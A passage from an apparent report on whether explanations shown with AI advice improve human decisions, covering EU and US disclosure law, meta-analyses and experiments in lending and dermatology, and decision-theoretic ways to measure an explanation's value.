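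London's argument is about choosing between systems. In many products, developers can add an explanation to an accurate model without changing its output, so his argument gives them no reason to leave the explanation out. It does suggest that they should judge the explanation as doctors should judge a drug, by its results rather than by how sensible it sounds.

### Explanations that expose bias

Accuracy may not be the only result that matters. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on real loans of $10,000. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

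If a researcher scored these decisions by repayment alone, the overrides would tend to count as errors, and the explanation would seem to have made the loan officers worse at their job. Someone who thinks lenders shouldn't penalise people for their race or sex would say the explanation had worked. If one reason for showing the explanation is to expose bias, then a test has to measure fairness as well as accuracy.

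*Explanations on Mute*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. In a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness, participants who earned more when borrowers repaid were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those with neutral pay. This gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so participants were probably avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading. A loan officer who can choose whether to open an explanation may therefore harm the applicant by leaving it closed.

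Chan also found that people undervalue explanations when fairness is not at issue. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew not to trust the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experiment guided them through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%. Low demand for an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is useless.

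### What the law requires

European and American laws already require explanations of some automated decisions, but they differ in who has to receive them.

| Law | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that controls the personal data | The person about whom a system makes an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences |
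| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The developer of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses the system | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer, with measures that the organisation using the system may have to carry out | The staff who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | A person whom the decision seriously and adversely affects | The role of the AI in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
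| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | An applicant whom the lender refuses | The specific principal reasons for the refusal |

The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR provision in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too poor. The Court held that the customer had a right to know, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The company might instead state how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court,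 which decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful. A rationale that a second model invents to fit the result, like the ones in the mole experiment, would presumably not comply.

The GDPR right is clearest for decisions that a system makes without real human involvement. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that in hospitals, having a doctor make the final decision is meant to protect the patient but may weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap for credit in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

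Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision, but it covers only certain listed uses, including credit scoring and emergency triage. Medical devices generally come under another part of the Act, so a user of the mole app probably couldn't rely on Article 86. The article is also unlikely to help loan applicants soon. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

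Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must either state the specific reasons or tell applicants how to obtain them. Telling an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, and the reasons have to be factors the lender actually considered. But the official commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and the applicant then has to guess whether the period was too short or too long.

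None of these laws explicitly requires anyone to test how an explanation affects decisions. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest, because it obliges developers to test high-risk systems for compliance with requirements that include Articles 13 and 14. A strict regulator could take this to include testing whether staff interpret the output correctly, though the Act does not expressly require that. In their guidelines on the GDPR, the European data protection authorities advise, but do not require, companies to try out information on user panels if they are unsure whether people will understand it.

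### What a duty to explain leaves open

A duty to explain requires the bank to give the applicant some explanation, but it doesn't specify what to write, how much detail to include or when to send it, and it can't guarantee that the applicant will understand. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes six main types of explanation. One gives the reasons for a decision, while others cover the data behind it, the people responsible for it, or the steps taken to make it fair. Even two accurate statements of the same reason, such as the two about residence, can give applicants different ideas of what to do next.

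Ankolekar notes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what makes an explanation meaningful in medical practice. She suggests checking whether patients can say, after an explanation, what the system recommends, how confident it is, what its main limitations are and what alternatives they have.

The choices therefore fall to developers, who may not be good at making them. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) had 124 graduate students design explanations for an imaginary medical device that would examine photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Most students on the course had experience in data science or software engineering, and the task took about eight hours. They had to explain both the device in general and its individual results, following a policy that required clear and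 accessible explanations. Some students received a one-sentence version of the policy and others a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave the purpose as preserving people's dignity, others as helping people and AI work together, and others gave no purpose.

None of these differences much affected what the students produced. Almost all (98%) of the explanations of individual results included an image with parts of the eye highlighted, often with no advice on how to read it. One participant printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the photograph had contributed to the result.

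The researchers ran a second experiment with 70 students, whose grades depended on following the detailed policy. These students met more of its requirements, but their explanations were hardly any easier to understand. Across both experiments, the researchers judged that readers would need to know about machine learning to understand 88% of the explanations. Only four explanations of individual results met the researchers' standard of an eighth-grade reading level. One participant objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

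Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations without showing them to patients or nurses, so the study can't establish how real users would have reacted. A company might also employ designers and consult doctors, which the students couldn't do. But students in the first experiment often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed, which is a good reason not to accept a developer's assurance that an explanation is clear.

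A few participants did much better. One told the patient, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", described the condition and advised seeing a specialist urgently. This gives the patient most of what they need without saying why the device reached its result, so the most useful text for a patient may not be an explanation of the output.

### Duties to inform that come with a user test

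EU medicines law combines a duty to inform with a test on users. A 2004 amendment requires manufacturers to consult the kinds of patients who will use a medicine, so that the leaflet in the packet is legible, clear and easy to use. In one method described in the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline, testers ask 20 people, in two rounds of ten, to find particular facts in the leaflet and show that they understand them. The leaflet passes if 90% can find the information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. A manufacturer whose leaflet fails has to revise it and can't leave it out of the packet instead.

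A bank could test its refusal letters in the same way for very little money, but passing would not guarantee that the letters worked well. In 2017 the Commission still considered the language of many medicine leaflets too complex, especially for older people and those with poor reading skills. The leaflet test also measures only whether people can find and understand the information, not whether they take the medicine correctly.

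A true statement can lead people to make a worse choice. In 2002 the US housing department proposed requiring mortgage brokers to disclose how much lenders paid them. James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the Federal Trade Commission tested the idea on more than 500 recent mortgage customers and published the results in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004). The disclosure led many participants to choose the more expensive of two loans, because it appeared only on loans from brokers and made those loans look more expensive than they were. A test of whether people understood the disclosed amount could easily have missed this effect.

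The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that better wording can make such duties work. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that a disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it. They think at least one of these steps nearly always fails. Each notice may be reasonable by itself, but people receive far too many to read. A leaflet test can't detect that problem, because its participants have agreed to read one document carefully.

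Their criticism is strongest against disclosures meant to improve people's everyday choices. An applicant who has just been refused a loan has a much better reason to read the letter, and can take it to an adviser. It may also be worth sending everyone a reason for the sake of the few who will find a mistake in it. Still, a bank that complies with the law can't assume its letters have helped anyone. It could check whether refused applicants can state what counted against them, whether they notice errors in their records, and whether they contest the refusal when they have good grounds. If a letter does badly on these checks, the bank has to write a better one, because it still owes the applicant a reason.

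## What experiments have found when explanations are shown

Researchers have compared explained with unexplained advice in dozens of experiments, on tasks from diagnosing skin diseases to guessing strangers' incomes. The results support a few general predictions about how explanations affect users' decisions, but they conflict often enough that a developer who relied on them instead of running a new experiment could be wrong about whether a particular product's explanation helps at all.

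### The average gain in accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies. It averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In every study, people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag expressed the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of five percentage points.

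Haag compared explained advice with no advice (4,589 participants) and with the same kind of advice alone (7,706 participants).

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained advice against advice alone, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

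People did much better with explained advice than with no advice, but most of that gain came from the advice itself. Without an advice-only group, the experiment would have greatly overstated the effect of the explanations.

Study quality also affected the result. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, the researchers left many participants out of the analysis or did not describe how they assigned people to groups. Explanations appeared to add 0.28 in the high-risk studies and only 0.05 in the low-risk ones, too little to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain over advice alone fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval just included zero. With the standard deviation of 10 points assumed above, that gain is less than one percentage point of accuracy.

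A rough calculation from Haag's figures suggests that the true effect of an explanation in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.3 to a gain of about 0.5. Much of this spread around the average comes from five unusual results. When Haag removed them, the average hardly changed and the remaining results agreed fairly well. This makes the average more credible, but a developer still can't tell in advance whether a new explanation will be one of the exceptions.

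Choosing a particular kind of explanation doesn't solve the problem. The average gain over advice alone was 0.11 for factor lists and heat maps, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Haag did not examine written rationales separately, although chatbots have made them very common. The analysis also measured only accuracy, so it could have missed a change in how readily people follow advice.

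### Explanations and feedback

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better when the people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed the people. Showing explanations did not change these results.

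Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only ten had given outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after each case. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people received both, the combination did 0.3 better, but this estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

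Feedback may matter because it lets users learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. A heat map could help users of the mole app only if they knew that the classifier is wrong more often when the colour falls beside the mole. Someone who saw the right answer after each of 50 moles might work this out, but they would have no way to discover it without feedback.

These figures are correlational, however. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while controlling for 12 other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the result held. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The loss of 0.31 comes from comparing people who used explained advice with the better of the person and the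 AI working alone, not with people who received the advice without an explanation, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the loss.

If feedback turns out to be the cause, its value will depend on how soon a product's users get it. A programmer who accepts an AI's correction can often run the program and see within seconds whether it works. The mole app's users may wait months to learn whether a mole was harmless, so the discouraging results from studies without feedback are more relevant to them.

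### Lay people and doctors judging skin

The mole experiment by Xu and colleagues is unusually informative because it separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main figures match those in the earlier preprint, according to *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026), which describes the published article.

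The researchers randomly assigned the 623 lay people to eight groups, one for each combination of four kinds of display and two orders of presentation. Half the groups judged each photograph first without the AI's help and then with it. The others had the AI's help from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the help disappeared from the screen.

Lay people classified 69.7% of the moles correctly without the AI and 75.8% with it. The gain varied with the display and with whether the AI was right.

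| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar cases | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

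These changes include the effect of the label itself. After subtracting that effect, the written explanation produced a gain of 4.8 points when the classifier was right and a loss of 6.5 points when it was wrong. The classifier correctly classified ten of every 12 moles, so the explanation added 2.9 points overall.

The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the overall gain. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. The extra loss from written explanations on wrong labels was barely statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated it at 4.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Each participant saw only two wrong labels, so this estimate is less precise than one might expect with 623 participants.

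Written explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people did about 12 points better with text than with heat maps and about nine points better than with similar cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that text is easier to take in because readers get a complete account and don't have to interpret colours or compare pictures. They also acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound especially confident. A different prompt or a newer model might have produced less persuasive text.

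An overall accuracy score counts missing a melanoma the same as mistaking a harmless mole for one, so it doesn't show which mistake the AI's help reduced. Across all four displays, that help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and 6.1 points overall. Because half the photographs showed melanomas, these figures imply a gain of only about one point on melanomas. The AI mainly stopped people from mistaking harmless moles for cancer and did little to help them recognise the cancers.

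The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Physicians who saw only the AI's prediction gained 25.8 points, while those who also saw a written explanation gained 17.7. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. But the difference was not statistically significant. Its interval is wide, from a disadvantage of 20.7 points for the written explanation to an advantage of 4.4, because fewer than 40 physicians saw each display. The result is a reason to test written explanations on doctors again, but it doesn't establish that doctors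 are better off without them.

Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues think this is because the physicians had the expertise to check the AI's reasons against what they already knew. That is plausible, but physicians who are right about one time in nine have very little accuracy to lose. To allow for the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave it to 320 medical students, and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. Someone who ignored the AI but couldn't recognise the diseases it got wrong would get the same label, so the comparison may partly reflect the students' weaker knowledge.

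One clear benefit of written explanations was that physicians who read them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI. A doctor who knows a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a specialist, which may be very valuable even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate.

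The order of presentation made no difference to final accuracy in either group. Participants did defer to the AI more when they saw its answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the university department where Xu works, stresses that this was true even of physicians. The largest rise, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who read written explanations. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups of about 19 each, so the rise amounts to three or four people. Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer is worth testing, but this experiment provides only weak evidence for it.

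### Does medical training protect people?

Medical students in another experiment reacted much as Xu's lay people did. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital and gave each 15 patients to prescribe for. For each patient, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and could divide the points again. A random half also read the model's reasons.

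When the recommendation was right, students who read the explanation put 93.7% of their points on the right drug, compared with 87.4% for those who saw only the recommendation. When it was wrong, those who read the explanation put 9.4% on the right drug, compared with 14.3% for the others. Overall, explanations raised the share of points on the right drug by 3.3 percentage points.

These changes came both from students who corrected a wrong first answer and from students who abandoned a right one. Among students who started with a wrong answer and then received a right recommendation, the explanations raised the share who chose the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. Among those who started with the right answer and then received a wrong recommendation, the explanations lowered that share from 35.7% to 21.3%, a change of about the same size.

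Showing students how uncertain the model was gave them no visible protection from wrong explanations. Some students saw the model's two best options with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Wrong explanations lowered their performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 when the model named a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities made the harm worse, but each figure has a standard error of more than two points, so the difference could easily be chance.

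The sizes of these effects are also uncertain because an undated draft of the same study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives different figures, with a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. The effects go in the same direction in both versions, but with the draft's figures the overall benefit would be about two points instead of three.

Other experiments with medical students have been less favourable to explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 111 novice students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

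Results for qualified clinicians are mixed. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes an experiment in which about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI advice they received came from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. Its explanation faithfully highlighted body fat as the basis for the diagnosis, which should have made clinicians suspicious. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, so explanations prevented only about a fifth of the loss.

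In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with AI. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless cases, rose from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7% with explanations. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Every dermatologist worked both with and without explanations. Haag excluded experiments with this design because what people learn in one condition can carry over into the next.

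In contrast, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations led to overreliance among 85 doctors and medical students, and that the effect depended on whether the advice and the explanation were each correct. Training probably helps people resist a bad explanation when they know enough about the case to spot the error. A medical degree doesn't guarantee that knowledge, so a developer can't assume that professional users won't be misled.

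### Making the explanation more persuasive

If text persuades people whether or not it is right, more persuasive text might do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 320 people recruited online in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half guessed whether a person in census records earned more than a certain income, and the other half guessed whether a secondary school student had passed a class. GPT-4o made a prediction in each case and was right roughly 70% of the time.

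Participants saw the prediction either alone or with an explanation in one of three styles. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to write neutrally, somewhat persuasively or extremely persuasively. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. After some practice, each person judged 20 cases and learned after every choice whether it was correct.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered their prediction that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and would lower their accuracy. But accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but the most persuasive style had less effect than the neutral one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off.

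Further analysis suggested that following a fairly accurate AI more often had not raised accuracy because much of the increase in reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong. About 30% of participants scored higher than the AI when they saw its prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when they saw either persuasive style, though this difference was not statistically significant. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the text had finished appearing.

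This experiment also bears on whether explanations work when people get feedback. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every choice, and their explanations still didn't improve decisions. Twenty cases may have been too few to learn from. Feedback may also have been unable to teach people to use the explanations to tell good advice from bad, because the explanations sounded much the same whether the prediction was right or wrong.

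### When users can check the answer

Earlier studies had often found that explanations raised accuracy. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues argued in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that many of these studies had used an AI that was clearly more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often, even a placebo explanation, would raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as people at judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Participants did better with the AI's advice, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

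In both medical experiments, too, explanations could raise average accuracy without helping anyone spot a mistake, by persuading people to defer to a more accurate model. Xu's classifier was right 83% of the time and the lay people 70%. Khanna's students averaged 62% on a test of similar questions, against 73% for GPT-4o.

An explanation helps people spot mistakes only if it makes checking worthwhile. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues treated the decision to check as a weighing of effort against reward. They asked participants to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation made little difference in a small maze, where people could easily find the exit themselves. In a large maze, which was tedious to solve, people who saw only the AI's answer tended to accept it. Marking the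 AI's route reduced overreliance, because following a marked route takes much less effort than finding one. Explanations that were harder to use helped less, and people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed experiments on AI advice in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone, and only when the explanations let the user verify the answer. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) draws on this argument to discuss what AI tools should offer radiologists.

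The two ideas fit together in a simple calculation. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from following wrong advice, d the chance that checking the explanation will expose the error, and c the effort of checking. Ignoring false alarms, checking is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c.

Suppose the advice is wrong one time in ten and following wrong advice loses the user 20 units. If checking always exposes the error, it saves two units per case on average, and a sensible user will check as long as the effort is less than that. If checking exposes only one error in 20, it saves a tenth of a unit, and most users would be right not to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly varied c, the effort of checking, while Fok and Weld are mainly concerned with d, whether checking can expose the error at all.

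The marked route in a maze is easy to follow, and the user will notice if it is blocked. The mole app's written rationale is also easy to check, since anyone can look at a photograph and compare the two halves of a mole. But some harmless moles are asymmetrical and some melanomas are not, so confirming the reason does not confirm the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented a sign that was absent, but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. A user who checks for such a sign may think it is there and become more confident in a wrong answer.

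A reader who checked every step of a reasoning trace for a difficult problem might well find an error, but this could take longer than solving the problem unaided. No explanation lets the user verify a forecast, such as whether a student will pass, because the information on the screen doesn't settle it. But a chatbot that answers a question about a contract can quote the relevant clause and link to it. The user can then check the answer in a few seconds, provided no other clause makes an exception.

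This account explains many of the results, but the evidence for it is limited. Mazes are artificial, and Fok and Weld were interpreting experiments whose results they already knew. It is also hard to judge how verifiable an explanation is before watching people try to use it. The highlighted body fat should have let clinicians catch the biased model, but most of the damage occurred anyway. Verifiability is therefore a good guide to which explanations to build, but a developer who has built one still doesn't know whether users will check it.

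### What a developer can predict

The figures from these experiments can be turned into a forecast. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, g the gain in accuracy that an explanation brings in those cases, and h the loss it causes in the others. The overall change is

a × g − (1 − a) × h,

which is positive if a is greater than h ÷ (g + h). This threshold is the accuracy below which the AI's explanations would make decisions worse on average. A developer usually has some idea of how accurate a system is, so forecasting would be easy if g and h were similar from one product to the next.

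| Experiment | Explanation | Change when the AI is right | Change when the AI is wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Heat map | +0.9 | −0.7 | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Similar cases | +2.3 | −2.4 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | Written | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
| Clinicians in the experiment reported by Axios | Factors the model used | +1.5 | +2.2 | None |

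The changes are in percentage points, relative to the same advice without an explanation. The figures for clinicians compare cases with an unbiased model and cases with a biased one, which is not quite the same as comparing right and wrong advice. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

Every row predicts that explanations will raise accuracy when the AI is right 90% of the time. This is somewhat encouraging for developers of very accurate systems, although correct explanations did not significantly help the novice students studied by Teng and colleagues. In harder cases, the predictions differ even on whether explanations help or hurt. If the mole app's classifier were right only half the time on blurred photographs, the figures for Xu's written explanations would predict a loss of about one point, and those from Khanna's students a gain of about one point.

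Forecasts of accuracy also leave out how serious each mistake is. Xu's written explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points overall, which is a benefit if all mistakes are equally bad. But suppose persuading someone to accept a wrong label does five times as much harm as persuading them to accept a right one does good. The threshold for those explanations then rises from 58% to 87%, above the classifier's actual accuracy of 83%, so the explanations do more harm than good. A developer could make this correction for any product, but only after deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

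An explanation will probably add little to the accuracy users achieve with the advice alone. A fluent written explanation will probably make people without expert knowledge more willing to follow the advice, including when it is wrong. An explanation is more likely to help if users can quickly check the answer with it. These predictions are fairly safe, and they are useful for choosing what to build and which risks to test for.

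The developer of the mole app can't learn from these experiments how many more people with a melanoma would stay at home after reading the app's written rationale. That number depends on how often the classifier misses melanomas in users' photographs, what those users would have done without the text, and how the text is worded. The format could matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three formats in an experiment with 101 radiologists: a diagnosis without an explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, and a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The experiments described here also used set tasks, whereas a field experiment would follow people making their own decisions. Marusich and colleagues designed their explanations themselves and knew the earlier research well, but they still mispredicted how people would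 respond.

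## Defining the decision and how much an explanation could improve it

A developer who can't predict an explanation's effect from earlier experiments has to run a new experiment, and needs to define what counts as a better decision before measuring anything. Researchers often skip this step. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 explainable AI papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

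### Writing the decision down

The definition usually fits on one page. For the mole app, it might look like this, using the invented costs from the earlier example.

| Question | Answer for the mole app |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The person with the mole, who has no medical training |
| What can they do? | See a doctor or leave the mole alone |
| What don't they know? | Whether the mole is a melanoma |
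| What does each outcome cost? | Seeing a doctor costs one unit, and leaving a melanoma alone costs 20 |
| What do they know before reading the explanation? | The app's label, what the mole looks like, and whether it has grown or started to itch |

Small changes to this page can change the best decision. Xu and colleagues counted both mistakes equally, so the best answer in their experiment was the more likely diagnosis. Someone who puts the chance of melanoma at 20% should answer "nevus" in the experiment but see a doctor in real life, because 20% is above the 5% threshold that these losses imply. If an explanation then lowers their estimate to 2%, they will stay at home, but their answer in the experiment will still be "nevus". The experiment could therefore miss the explanation's most important effect.

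The last row is the hardest to fill in, because users often have information that the AI doesn't. The developer can learn about this by asking a few people to decide with the advice alone and comparing their choices with the true answers.

### When a study can show that people decided badly

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can't call a decision bad unless a best decision exists and participants have enough information to find it. The best decision has the highest expected score, given what the person knows at the time. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain was forecast has decided well, even if it doesn't rain.

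They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which 500 people each decide whether to book 20 flights. An AI that is right 80% of the time predicts whether each flight will be late. Participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down one that would have been on time. Those who see explanations follow the AI's wrong predictions more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

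But nobody has told the participants how often flights are late. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a warning of a delay is right 80% of the time, and participants should heed it. If only one flight in ten is late, the AI gives eight correct warnings and 18 false ones in every 100 flights, so participants should book anyway. They see a score for the AI's confidence, but the instructions don't make clear which probability it represents. People who guess differently about these facts will make different choices, and all of them may be reasoning well.

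Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI advice, published between 2018 and 2021, against this standard. In 39, participants faced an uncertain question with a true answer, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these gave participants enough information to find the best decision, three of them in only some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay.

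Hullman and colleagues defend this standard even though people outside the laboratory rarely know such probabilities and rely on their own experience instead. They argue that a study which depends on that experience also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They accept, though, that a randomised experiment can show that one group made more mistakes than another, even if participants lacked the information to do well.

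Knowing that people make worse decisions with an explanation may be enough for a developer to decide whether to show it. Telling participants how common melanomas are could even make the test less realistic if the app's users don't know this. The developer needs the stricter standard to find out why the explanation failed. Users may have started with the wrong idea of how often the app is wrong, misread the heat map, given it too much weight, or judged the risk correctly and still chosen the wrong action. Each of these faults needs a different remedy.

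### The most an explanation could add

Once the developer has written down the decision, they can calculate how well an ideal user would do. For example, an AI might be right 80% of the time on a task with two options. Its explanations contain a visible flaw, such as a reason that plainly doesn't fit the case, in 50% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 5% of the cases where it is right. Users know these rates but have no other information.

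| Per 100 cases | AI right | AI wrong | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaw | 4 | 10 | Reject the advice |
| No visible flaw | 76 | 10 | Follow the advice |
| All cases | 80 | 20 | Follow, if there is no explanation |

Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 80%. Someone who rejects the advice only when they see a flaw gets 76 of 100 cases right by following it and 10 by rejecting it, and so scores 86%. No other rule based on the same information does better, so the explanation can add at most six percentage points.

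Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, call the higher figure the rational benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the information shown. They call the lower figure the rational baseline, the best score someone can get by treating every case alike. As in Good's theorem, the benchmark can't be below the baseline.

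If a is the AI's accuracy, w the share of wrong cases with a flaw and r the share of right cases with one, the most that the explanation can add is

(1 − a) × w − a × r,

or zero if this is negative. If flaws were equally common in right and wrong cases, the explanation could add nothing here, and if it made people agree with the AI more often, that would be persuasion. Flaws have to be more than a ÷ (1 − a) times as common in wrong cases as in right ones, which is four times for this AI and 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time. Here they are ten times as common. The explanation that adds up to six points at 80% accuracy would therefore add nothing at 95%, because most of the flaws that users saw would be in cases where the AI was right.

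The answer can change depending on how much harm each error causes. In the next table, rejecting right advice always causes one unit of harm, while the harm from following wrong advice varies.

| Cost of following wrong advice | Lowest total cost without the explanation | Lowest total cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (always follow) | 14 (reject when there is a flaw) | 6 |
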